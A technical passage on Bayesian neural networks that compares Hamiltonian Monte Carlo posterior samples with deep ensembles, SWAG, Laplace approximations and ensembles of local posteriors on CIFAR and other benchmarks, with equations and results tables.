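If single-mode methods lose to deep ensembles because they approximate the posterior badly, then samples from the posterior itself should beat an ensemble. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tested this by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on one small image classifier for tens of millions of training epochs. HMC is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that converges to the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They offered HMC as a reference for judging methods that need less compute, and researchers still use it that way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for example, treats HMC as the "gold standard" when comparing variational inference with ensembles.

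### How HMC draws a sample

The simplest Markov chain samplers propose a random change to the weights and then accept or reject it. With hundreds of thousands of weights, nearly every large random change makes the network much worse, so the steps have to be tiny and successive samples are almost identical. HMC uses the gradient to travel further while staying among plausible weights. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. With f(w) = log p(data | w) + log p(w), the particle's total energy is

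H(w, m) = −f(w) + ½‖m‖²

where the momentum m has one entry per weight. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a new momentum m from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the particle's motion with many small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half: m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w).
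3. Accept the final weights w′ with probability min{1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′))}. After a rejection, the old weights count as a sample again.

Exact motion would conserve energy, so the acceptance probability would always be 1. The finite steps introduce errors, which the third step corrects. For example, if the energy rises by 0.5, the acceptance probability is 0.61. The first samples still depend on the starting point, so users discard them as "burn-in".

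The duration τ of each simulated trajectory determines how similar successive samples are. Suppose the posterior for a weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α. The particle then oscillates around zero, and after a quarter of a cycle, at τ = πα/2, its position is α times its initial momentum. Because that momentum is drawn at random for each trajectory, the new weight doesn't depend on the old one. Izmailov and colleagues used this duration with α set to the prior's standard deviation, because most weights had about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior.

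Their prior had a variance of 1/5, which makes τ about 0.70. With leapfrog steps of 0.00001, each sample took 70,248 steps. Larger steps would require less computation but be less accurate. The average acceptance probability was 72% at this step size and 22% at one ten times larger. *Bayesian neural networks for predicting uncertainty in full-field material response* (2024) notes that heavy computation and trial-and-error tuning have mostly limited HMC to problems with few dimensions.

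### The set-up and its cost

Every leapfrog step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes as much computation as one epoch of training. Estimating the gradient from small batches, as ordinary training does, would add noise and bias the samples. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 TPU chips and used 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so that the data divided evenly among them.

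The network was a ResNet-20 with a smooth activation function. It used a type of normalisation that treats each image separately, instead of batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. The experiment used no data augmentation, because random crops and mirror images would make the posterior density random, and the resulting loss cannot be cleanly interpreted as a likelihood.

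They ran three chains from different initialisations, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. Each sample took about an hour. The 720 samples required about 50 million epochs, or 61 million with burn-in. The deep ensemble in the comparison had 50 networks and required 25,000 epochs.

### Whether the chains covered the posterior

No test can prove that a chain has converged, because most of the posterior mass might lie in a region the chain never reached. A common check, R̂, compares the variance of the samples pooled from all chains with the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 if every chain covers the same range and larger if the chains are stuck in different places.

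R̂ for the predicted probabilities on test data was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% for a second network that classified film reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. These differences are not necessarily a problem, since reordering hidden units alone would produce them without changing the network's predictions.

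With computation held fixed, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one long chain. This is surprising if different predictions come mainly from isolated modes, because a single HMC chain is extremely unlikely to jump between them. Yet on some test images, samples from one chain alternated between giving the correct class a probability near 1 and near 0. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior has connected regions containing many different functions, and that HMC can move through them. On a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to sit on separate peaks, although the chain had moved between them.

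This changes the one-mode explanation somewhat. A method may be able to find varied predictions within a single connected region, but only if it follows the region's shape more closely than a Gaussian can.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, doubt that the chains represent the posterior faithfully. They reanalysed the published samples by measuring how often all three chains predict the same class, a stricter test than the original comparison of one chain with the other two combined. Even in the original comparison, one chain agreed with the other two on only 94.0% of clean test images and 86.0% of corrupted ones. The average total variation between their predictions (half the sum, over the classes, of the absolute differences in probability) was 0.074 on clean images.

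A rough calculation suggests that chance alone does not explain this gap. Even on an image where half of all posterior samples are certain of one class and half of another, the most variable case with two classes, an average of 240 independent samples would typically differ from an average of 480 by about 0.03. The measured gap is 0.074, averaged over all images, including many easy ones. Either successive samples are strongly correlated or the chains occupy different regions, and in both cases 240 samples are too few for one chain to cover the posterior. "Near-exact" therefore means much closer to the true posterior than earlier methods came, but the remaining error is unknown.

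### Results on clean images

HMC had higher accuracy and test log-likelihood than the deep ensemble, stochastic-gradient sampling and variational inference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. Calibration errors were similar for all methods except the single network, which was overconfident. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for one HMC chain and the other methods. SGLD is the noisy form of gradient descent described earlier, and the cyclical sampler adds momentum and a cyclical learning rate to it.

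| Method | Samples averaged | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 240 | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| Single network | 1 | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 50 | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |
| SGLD | 900 | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
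| Cyclical sampler | 180 | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |

Agreement between HMC chains is 94.0%, so the other methods' agreement with HMC is easier to judge against that figure than against 100%. By that standard, the deep ensemble is fairly close to HMC, and much closer than variational inference is.

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, scored the published chains together and trained new ensembles of 50 networks for comparison. On CIFAR-10, HMC had an accuracy of 90.7% and an NLL of 0.307, while the ensemble had 88.8% and 0.339. The ensemble was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.028 against 0.059 for HMC. HMC was underconfident, so temperature scaling might lower its NLL further. The gap in accuracy and NLL was larger on CIFAR-100, where the chains supplied only 120 samples. HMC had an accuracy of 67.4%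 and an NLL of 1.205, while the ensemble had 62.8% and 1.477.

These results are less favourable to HMC under a fixed test-time budget. Averaging 720 samples takes 720 forward passes and 720 stored networks, more than fourteen times as many as Balabanov and colleagues' 50-network ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues also report a short run of 50 HMC iterations on CIFAR-10, which reached an NLL of 0.331, only slightly better than the ensemble's 0.339. Most of HMC's advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from the extra passes. The comparison is rough because the short run skipped the accept-or-reject step and the two figures come from different experiments.

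Leaving out data augmentation matters even more. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) trained the same kind of ResNet-20 with a different recipe, and a single network reached 92.5% accuracy, compared with the 90.3% the paper measured for hundreds of near-exact HMC samples. Its deep ensemble reached 94.4%, with an NLL of 0.174 compared with 0.320 for the HMC samples. Augmentation probably accounts for much of the difference, though the recipes also differ in other ways.

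HMC therefore beats a deep ensemble when both use the same unaugmented images, which supports the idea that poor approximation limits the simpler Bayesian methods. This result doesn't show that the posterior beats the best ensemble one can train.

Augmentation also explains an earlier result that seemed to count against the Bayesian approach. Wenzel and colleagues found in 2020 that Bayesian networks predict well only with a "cold" posterior. This is the posterior density raised to the power 1/T, with T below 1, which concentrates the samples on the best-fitting weights. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code using a ResNet-20 with their own kind of normalisation. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without.

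### Corrupted images

The ranking reversed on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. One HMC chain averaged 70.9% accuracy, about the same as a single ordinary network and six points below the deep ensemble. Under the strongest corruptions, the full set of HMC samples did worse than the single network. Balabanov and colleagues found the same pattern in the NLL, which was 0.879 for HMC and 0.647 for their ensemble.

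Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the individual samples. Training moves the weights toward a peak of the posterior, but in so many dimensions most of the probability lies away from the peaks, where the training loss is higher. Each HMC sample is therefore a worse classifier than a trained network. Averaging the samples more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. In a smaller test on handwritten digits with strong noise, an ordinary network was about 60% accurate and a single HMC sample about 20%. Sampling at T = 0.001, which keeps the weights close to a peak, removed the gap between HMC and ordinary training.

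The two-feature classifier from the beginning suggests another reason. Because x₂ was always zero in training, the posterior for w₂ is the same as the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 and w₁ is 2, a quarter of the posterior samples predict the wrong class at x₁ = x₂ = 1 when x₂ is only noise. The average probability of the right class is about 0.72. Weight decay sets w₂ to zero in every ensemble member, so the noise has no effect on the ensemble, which gives the right class a probability of 0.88. The posterior's lower confidence would be justified if x₂ carried information, but corruption mostly adds noise and can easily change features that hardly varied in training.

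SGLD, which follows the posterior less exactly than HMC, had the highest accuracy on corrupted images. The robustness that Ovadia and colleagues found in deep ensembles is thus unlikely to come from approximating the posterior closely. Izmailov and colleagues even suggest that when a Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, this may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

The posterior was more useful for spotting unfamiliar images. HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853 when their confidence was used to tell CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two were almost equal when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100 (0.857 and 0.853). A specialised detector scored 0.991 on the house numbers.

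### What a deep ensemble approximates

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, argue that ensembles approximate the Bayesian model average and are wrongly presented as a non-Bayesian rival to methods such as variational inference. The average is an integral, and random sampling is only one way to estimate it. With a budget of 10 to 100 weight settings, it is better to choose settings that have high posterior probability and make different predictions. Independent training runs can find such settings, whereas a second sample from the same small region adds little. In a one-dimensional regression problem, they compared a deep ensemble and a variational Gaussian with 5,000 HMC samples. Each network added to the ensemble brought its prediction noticeably closer to HMC's, but further samples from the variational Gaussian barely helped.

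They also answer the objection that ensembles have no prior, pointing out that weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian one. Another objection is that an ensemble combines models instead of expressing doubt about which is right. They reply that with enough data the posterior and the ensemble both collapse to one model. Monte Carlo dropout, which the literature usually calls Bayesian, does not, because it keeps its random masks however much data there is.

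The most serious objection is that a growing ensemble does not converge to the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two modes, one with 90% of the probability, but random initialisations reach both equally often. A very large ensemble will then put half its members in each mode. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, point out that exploring several modes does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution. Wilson and Izmailov accept this but reply that the Laplace approximation and Gaussian variational inference do not converge to the posterior either. Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves open how large the error is.

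D'Angelo and Fortuin's remedy is to train the members together and make them repel one another. One version updates member i by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ε [∇ log p(wᵢ | data) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)]

where ε is the step size, the gradients are with respect to wᵢ, and the kernel k is large when two members are close. The first term pulls the member towards higher posterior probability, as in ordinary training. The second estimates where members are already crowded and pushes it away. The forces balance when the density of members has the same slope as the posterior, so a large enough ensemble can spread out to match it.

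Repulsion between weights may not help if the predictions stay the same. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) describes variants that apply repulsion to the networks' outputs, internal features or input gradients instead.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put all these methods into one framework. They look for a distribution Q over weights that minimises

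L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ D(Q, P)

where ℓ is the training loss, P is a reference distribution such as the prior, and D measures how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ is 1, the minimiser is the posterior. Without the second term, there is no unique answer when several weight settings share the lowest loss, because any mixture of them does equally well. A plain ensemble is in this position, and its initialisations decide which mixture it ends up with. Wild and colleagues add a second term that makes the members interact. They prove that the resulting ensemble approaches a single best distribution as the number of members and the training time grow.

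These guarantees have not produced better predictions. McAfee and Barnes note that ensembles with proofs of convergence do not beat plain ones, possibly because there are so many modes that independent runs seldom reach the same one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Seligmann and colleagues, a related method that pushes members apart in weight space came slightly closer to HMC's probabilities than the plain ensemble did, but it was less accurate (92.7% against 94.4%) and had a higher NLL (0.255 against 0.174).

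*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) reaches a different conclusion by changing the prior. Empirical Bayes learns the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. Variational inference trades fit to the data against the divergence of the approximate posterior q from the prior. If the prior can be any distribution, the best choice is q itself, which makes the divergence zero. The fit is then best when q contains only weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. Since these all fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the highest likelihood is therefore an exact Bayesian average under a prior that consists of point masses on those members.

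The proof is sound, but it explains less than the title suggests. A single network that reaches the highest likelihood satisfies the same conditions, and so does any collection of such networks from one low-loss region. The result therefore cannot explain why independent runs make the best ensembles. It also depends on the members fitting the data equally well. If two networks differ by only 0.0001 in mean loss over 50,000 images, their log-likelihoods differ by 5. If the prior weights them equally, the better one gets about 148 times the posterior weight of the other, whereas a deep ensemble weights them equally.

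### When a closer match predicts less well

Seligmann and colleagues used the published HMC samples to test newer single-mode methods on CIFAR-10. They conclude that matching the posterior depends more on a good local approximation than on having several modes. The last column below is the average confidence, which follows from their accuracy and signed calibration error.

| Method | Total variation from HMC | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy | NLL | Average confidence |
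|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | – | – | 90.3% | 0.320 | 83.5% |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 91.0% | 92.1% | 0.250 | 87.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 92.0% | 92.7% | 0.216 | 92.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 0.174 | 94.1% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.169 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 0.282 | 96.4% |

SWAG and dropout matched HMC's probabilities better than the ensemble did, and their lead in total variation grew on corrupted images. The ensemble's most likely class matched HMC's slightly more often. The two measures differ because total variation also depends on confidence. If HMC gives a class 0.80 and another method gives it 0.99, the total variation is at least 0.19 even though both rank that class first. HMC was the least confident method in the table, so a method can come closer to it partly by being less confident.

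These results compare predictions, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show which method best matches the posterior over weights. The test-time budgets also differed, since the local methods averaged 50 samples and the ensembles apparently had five members. The last-layer Laplace approximation and standard mean-field variational inference, both local methods, were further from the HMC predictions than the ensemble was. MultiSWAG, which gives each ensemble member its own SWAG distribution, reduced the total variation to 0.107.

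The ensemble was further from HMC than SWAG was, yet it predicted better. The same pattern appears between two ensembles trained with different recipes. Izmailov and colleagues' ensemble had an accuracy of 88.5% and a total variation from HMC of 0.115, while Seligmann and colleagues' ensemble was both more accurate (94.4%) and further from HMC (0.144). The posterior that HMC sampled had a generic Gaussian prior and no data augmentation. A method that departs from this posterior may predict better because it uses information that the posterior leaves out, such as augmented images.

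Balabanov and colleagues show that matching HMC closely can also be useful at a modest test-time budget. Their "stochastic ensemble" consists of 50 networks trained independently with dropout. Each network uses one random mask per prediction, so the ensemble needs 50 forward passes. They tuned the dropout rate to match HMC, not to maximise accuracy. Without data augmentation, the ensemble agreed with HMC on 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary ensemble. It also had a lower NLL than HMC itself (0.301 against 0.307) with about a fourteenth as many forward passes. Using more masks per network changed little, so much of the gain probably comes from training with dropout, which reduces overfitting. On corrupted images, the dropout ensemble again agreed with HMC more often than the ordinary ensemble did, but it was less accurate than the ordinary ensemble (76.3% against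 78.5%).

Sharma and colleagues question whether approximating the posterior over every weight is worthwhile. In a small regression network, they used HMC to sample only the weights in the first hidden layer and kept the rest fixed at their trained values. This represented uncertainty as well as sampling all the weights did, and training was about seven times faster. Across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior, they found no systematic benefit from treating all the weights as random.

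## Adding a local posterior to each member of an ensemble

A deep ensemble uses one weight setting per basin and leaves out the many nearby settings that fit the training data almost as well. Sampling around each member would include them. Fort and colleagues found that averaging over both members and local samples beat averaging over either alone, though it also used more forward passes. Later work supports the combination for ensembles of a few networks, but with ten or twenty networks, a plain ensemble usually predicts ordinary test data better.

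### Ensembles of SWAG models

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, proposed MultiSWAG. It trains K networks independently, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and averages predictions over the mixture

q(w) = (1/K) Σₖ N(w̄ₖ, Σₖ)

They drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so ten training runs required 200 forward passes per prediction. They also tested MultiSWA, which uses only the K means w̄ₖ and takes K passes, the same number as a plain ensemble.

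The main test used a 20-layer ResNet and the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. On blurred images, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG both had a lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) than a plain ensemble with only a few training runs. Under strong blur, MultiSWAG stayed clearly ahead with more runs, and other corruptions showed similar trends. MultiSWA gives the fairer comparison because it had the same test-time budget as the plain ensemble, while MultiSWAG used twenty times as many passes.

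In a second experiment, Wilson and Izmailov studied double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets wider. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 after reshuffling 20% of the training labels. A single SWAG model still showed the rise in error, but MultiSWAG with ten training runs improved steadily with width.

The published NeurIPS reviews of the paper qualify both results. One reviewer observed that for some corruptions the plain ensemble had nearly caught up with MultiSWAG at ten members, and asked for scores on clean images. The reviewer also noted that the double-descent experiment did not include a plain ensemble. The response gave figures for one, which the reviewer read as accuracies. They rose from 60% at the smallest width to 71.4% at the largest, dipping only 0.1 points along the way. MultiSWAG looked perhaps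 one point better at the larger widths. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from independent training runs, and little of it from the local Gaussians.

### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

Laplace approximations offer a way to do the same thing with much less computation. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, took an ordinary ensemble of five trained networks and fitted a Gaussian to the last layer of each. The earlier layers stay fixed, so for a given image each network's scores are a linear function of its random weights and also follow a Gaussian. If class i has mean score mᵢ and variance vᵢ, a standard approximation replaces the score with

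zᵢ = mᵢ / √(1 + πvᵢ/8)

and applies the softmax as usual. No sampling is necessary. In a two-class problem with a single score of mean 4 and variance 8, the divisor is about 2.04, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. This resembles temperature scaling, except that the divisor depends on the class and the image. On unfamiliar images the variance can be larger, which lowers the confidence further.

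The table gives results for a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The detection scores measure how well confidence separates CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. The times are for the whole CIFAR-10 test set.

| Method | Mean confidence, CIFAR-10 | Mean confidence, house numbers | Detection, house numbers | Detection, CIFAR-100 | Prediction time | Memory |
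|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.2% | 77.5% | 91.7 | 90.0 | 1.2 s | 11 MB |
| SWAG | 95.1% | 69.3% | 91.6 | 88.2 | 21.9 s | 440 MB |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.1% | 60.5% | 93.6 | 90.8 | 1.1 s | 12 MB |
| Plain ensemble | 96.1% | 62.8% | 95.4 | 91.3 | 3.8 s | 55 MB |
| MultiSWAG | 94.5% | 57.0% | 95.6 | 91.1 | 114.5 s | 2,200 MB |
| Laplace mixture | 93.8% | 52.3% | 96.2 | 92.0 | 4.0 s | 58 MB |

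The Laplace mixture detected unfamiliar images best and took only 6% longer than the plain ensemble. It also had the best log-likelihood and calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at every strength of corruption. On those images, even a single network with a last-layer Laplace approximation beat the five-member ensemble. Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that covering several modes is not the only reason ensembles usually perform better. The comparison somewhat favours the Laplace methods because they used a prior variance tuned on 2,000 held-out images, while the ensemble had no tuned parameter. Tuning a temperature for the ensemble would have made the comparison fairer.

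There were also early signs that the mixture could be underconfident. Its average confidence on clean images was 93.8%, which was slightly too low if it was at least as accurate as a single network (94.8%). On mildly corrupted ImageNet images, a plain ensemble of three was better calibrated than the mixture. The mixture was better calibrated on severely corrupted images, but the two had similar log-likelihoods. Eschenhagen and colleagues suggest that the plain ensemble was already well calibrated and that the Laplace step made it underconfident.

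### Reshaping the Gaussian

The posterior over a network's last layer is not exactly Gaussian, so the Laplace approximation may fit it badly. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig (2022), in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks*, correct its shape with a normalizing flow, a chain of simple invertible functions that turns one distribution into another. They draw w₀ from the Laplace Gaussian q₀ and pass it through the chain F. The result, w = F(w₀), has density

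q(w) = q₀(w₀) / |det J(w₀)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of F. Dividing by the determinant accounts for how much F stretches or compresses the space around w₀. Training adjusts F to minimise KL(q‖p), the same divergence as in variational inference. Starting from the Laplace Gaussian means that a short chain is enough. With five functions, the whole refinement took 20 epochs of 3.4 seconds, or just over a minute.

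Kristiadi and colleagues argue that a better fit also reduces the number of samples needed at test time. More samples reduce random error, but they cannot correct a distribution with the wrong shape. The researchers compared 10,000 samples from a last-layer Laplace approximation with ten from HMC, also run on only the last layer. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, the ten HMC samples had an NLL of 0.275 and the 10,000 Laplace samples 0.311. On CIFAR-10 the scores were much closer, at 0.158 for HMC and 0.161 for Laplace.

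The next table shows NLLs for single networks. The Laplace and refined methods averaged 20 samples and HMC averaged 600.

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.312 | 0.170 | 0.937 |
| Ordinary network, temperature-scaled | 0.269 | 0.155 | 0.916 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Refined Laplace, chain of ten | 0.270 | 0.158 | 0.904 |
| Last-layer HMC | 0.270 | 0.158 | 0.885 |

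Refinement brought the Laplace approximation close to HMC, which supports the claim about samples. But temperature scaling, which needs only one forward pass and one tuned parameter, did about as well as HMC on Fashion-MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The refined posterior did better than temperature scaling only on CIFAR-100.

The method also works poorly when it covers more than the last layer. In a small two-layer network with a posterior over all the weights, even a chain of 30 functions closed only about a quarter of the gap in NLL between Laplace and HMC.

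### Ensembles of up to twenty members

These studies left open whether local posteriors still help in larger ensembles. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*. For image classification, they used two sizes of wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and the smaller one on CIFAR-100. They also trained a small BERT language model, without the usual pre-training, to classify film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset), and a graph network to predict the energy of molecules (QM9).

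For each combination of model and dataset, they trained 30 networks from different initialisations and fitted three local posteriors to each: SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation, and the same approximation refined by a normalizing flow. They formed 30 random ensembles each of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. Every ensemble with local posteriors averaged predictions over 200 samples in total, divided equally among its members. A fourth alternative, SWA, used only the mean of each SWAG Gaussian.

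They ranked the five methods by test log-likelihood for each dataset and random seed. The table shows each method's average rank, where 1 is best.

| Number of networks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| SWA | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Refined Laplace | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

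With a single network, SWAG performed best and the plain network performed worst. At ten members, the plain ensemble outperformed all the others. The earlier studies do not contradict this, because they tested small ensembles or corrupted images, and SWAG still had a slight lead here at five members.

Average ranks hide the size of the differences, which were often small. The CIFAR-100 scores show both the size and the change of order:

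| | NLL, 1 network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Calibration error, 1 network | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.022 | 0.885 | 0.799 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| SWA | 1.002 | 0.876 | 0.796 | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
| SWAG | 0.960 | 0.863 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.772 | 0.020 | 0.079 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.792 | 0.779 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| Refined Laplace | 0.995 | 0.896 | 0.836 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.013 | 0.103 |

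These scores closely follow a curve of the form c + b/K, which Lobacheva and colleagues fitted to growing ensembles. Fitting it to the results for 1 and 20 networks gives 0.741 + 0.281/K for the plain ensemble and 0.762 + 0.198/K for SWAG, and both formulas are within 0.004 of the scores in between. Local sampling reduces b, the part of the loss that adding members can remove, but raises c, the part that remains however many members there are. By these formulas, the two curves cross at about four networks, and nine plain networks match twenty SWAG models.

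The other tasks showed the same pattern, with some exceptions. On the film reviews, the plain ensemble and both Laplace versions had the same NLL at 20 members (0.388), and SWAG was slightly worse (0.397). On the molecules, SWAG and the refined Laplace approximation remained slightly better than the plain ensemble. The 20-member results are also less precise than results from 30 independent ensembles would be, because any two of the ensembles share about 13 networks on average.

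The refined Laplace approximation did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-100. Kristiadi and colleagues had found that refinement lowered the NLL of a single network there by about 0.08, but Jordahn and colleagues found a difference of only 0.002. This may be because Kristiadi and colleagues set the prior variance of the unrefined approximation from the training data alone, while Jordahn and colleagues tuned it on held-out images. The flow may have little to improve when the Gaussian is already well tuned.

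### Four possible explanations

Jordahn and colleagues varied the total number of samples and found that scores had stopped improving by 200 for every method and dataset. More forward passes would therefore not have changed the ranking, even though splitting 200 samples among the 20 members of an ensemble left each local posterior with only ten.

The way they divided the samples among the members does not explain it either. Drawing each sample from a randomly chosen member could by chance give some members too much influence, but the main results already used equal division. Equal division did slightly better than random selection in every case except SWAG on the film reviews.

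Weighting the members equally could also be a mistake if some local posteriors are much better than others. Jordahn and colleagues tested this with the smaller ResNet on both CIFAR datasets by choosing the weights that gave the best predictions on held-out data. These weights were almost exactly equal. On a scale where 1 means perfectly equal, they scored 0.99997 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99999 on CIFAR-100.

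The width of the Gaussians did matter. For SWAG and the Laplace approximation, they multiplied every covariance matrix by a number λ between 0.001 and 1. At 0.001, SWAG is effectively SWA, and the Laplace mixture is effectively a plain ensemble. Shrinking the Gaussians improved the log-likelihood in nearly every case. On CIFAR-10, SWAG ensembles with an intermediate width beat both the plain ensemble and the full-width version, most clearly with five and ten members. So some local averaging may still help an ensemble, but less of it than works best for a single network.

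### The contribution of the SWAG mean

Part of SWAG's advantage comes from the mean of its Gaussian, which tends to lie nearer the centre of the low-loss region than an ordinary trained network does. SWA uses this mean alone, without sampling, so comparing plain networks, SWA and SWAG separates the effect of moving to the centre from the effect of averaging predictions over samples from the Gaussian.

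For an ensemble of 20 smaller ResNets on CIFAR-10, the NLL was 0.139 for the plain ensemble, 0.134 with SWA and 0.143 with SWAG. Moving the members to their SWA means lowered the NLL, but sampling around those means raised it above the plain ensemble's. On the molecules, where a higher log-likelihood is better, the plain ensemble scored 3.356, SWA 3.424 and SWAG 3.382. SWAG beat the plain ensemble there only because its means were better. With a single network, sampling helped on the image tasks. On CIFAR-10, SWA lowered the NLL from 0.222 to 0.210, and SWAG lowered it to 0.180.

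SWA does not always help. On the film reviews, it raised one network's NLL from 0.412 to 0.486. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that the language model, which had little data and no pre-training, was already prone to overfitting and that the extra training made this worse.

### Why calibrated members can make an underconfident ensemble

Jordahn and colleagues tuned each local posterior to give the best predictions from a single network. This also improved that network's calibration. Wu and Gales had noted in 2021 that averaging calibrated networks can produce an underconfident ensemble.

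Suppose that three classifiers choose between two equally common classes. Each gives its choice a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When all three agree, the average probability of their choice is 0.8, but they are right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the average probability of the majority's choice is 0.6, but the majority is right 80% of the time. Overall, the ensemble is right 89.6% of the time, but its average confidence is 70.4%.

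If each classifier is overconfident and assigns probability 0.95 to its chosen class, the ensemble's average confidence rises to 80.6%. Its accuracy stays at 89.6%, so it is better calibrated than the ensemble of calibrated members. The effect is in the same direction but smaller for real networks, because they make many of the same errors.

The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. With one network, the refined Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error of any method (0.013), but with 20 it had the highest (0.103). Accuracy hardly differed: all five 20-member ensembles scored between 79.1% and 79.4%. The differences in NLL therefore seem to come mainly from confidence, which temperature scaling could adjust but was not used to correct here. By the standard that Ashukha and colleagues set, the results show that a plain ensemble needs less adjustment on ordinary data, but not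 that its predictions would still be better if each method used its best temperature.

Jordahn and colleagues suggest tuning the local posteriors jointly for the ensemble instead of separately. Their experiment with narrower Gaussians is a simple version of this. Other possible causes they mention include poor priors and crude approximations. SWAG and the Laplace approximation assume a Gaussian shape, and both Laplace methods ignore uncertainty outside the last layer.

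### Unfamiliar inputs

Lower confidence is more useful when an input belongs to none of the training classes. Jordahn and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 networks on house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, the film-review models on sentences from financial news, and the molecule models on a second chemical dataset. In small ensembles, local posteriors improved both the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the log-likelihood on ordinary test data. With 10 or 20 members, local posteriors still improved detection slightly, but usually gave a worse log-likelihood on ordinary data than the plain ensemble. The best local method for detecting unfamiliar inputs depended on the dataset and the network. On the molecules, SWA ensembles did better than SWAG ensembles.

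Whether the small gain in detection justifies the less accurate probabilities depends on the use. Uniformly low confidence does little harm in a system that only flags the most unusual inputs for human review, because it only needs a good ranking. The gain may not be worthwhile if the system needs accurate probabilities to weigh against how harmful different errors would be.

### Local posteriors learned during training

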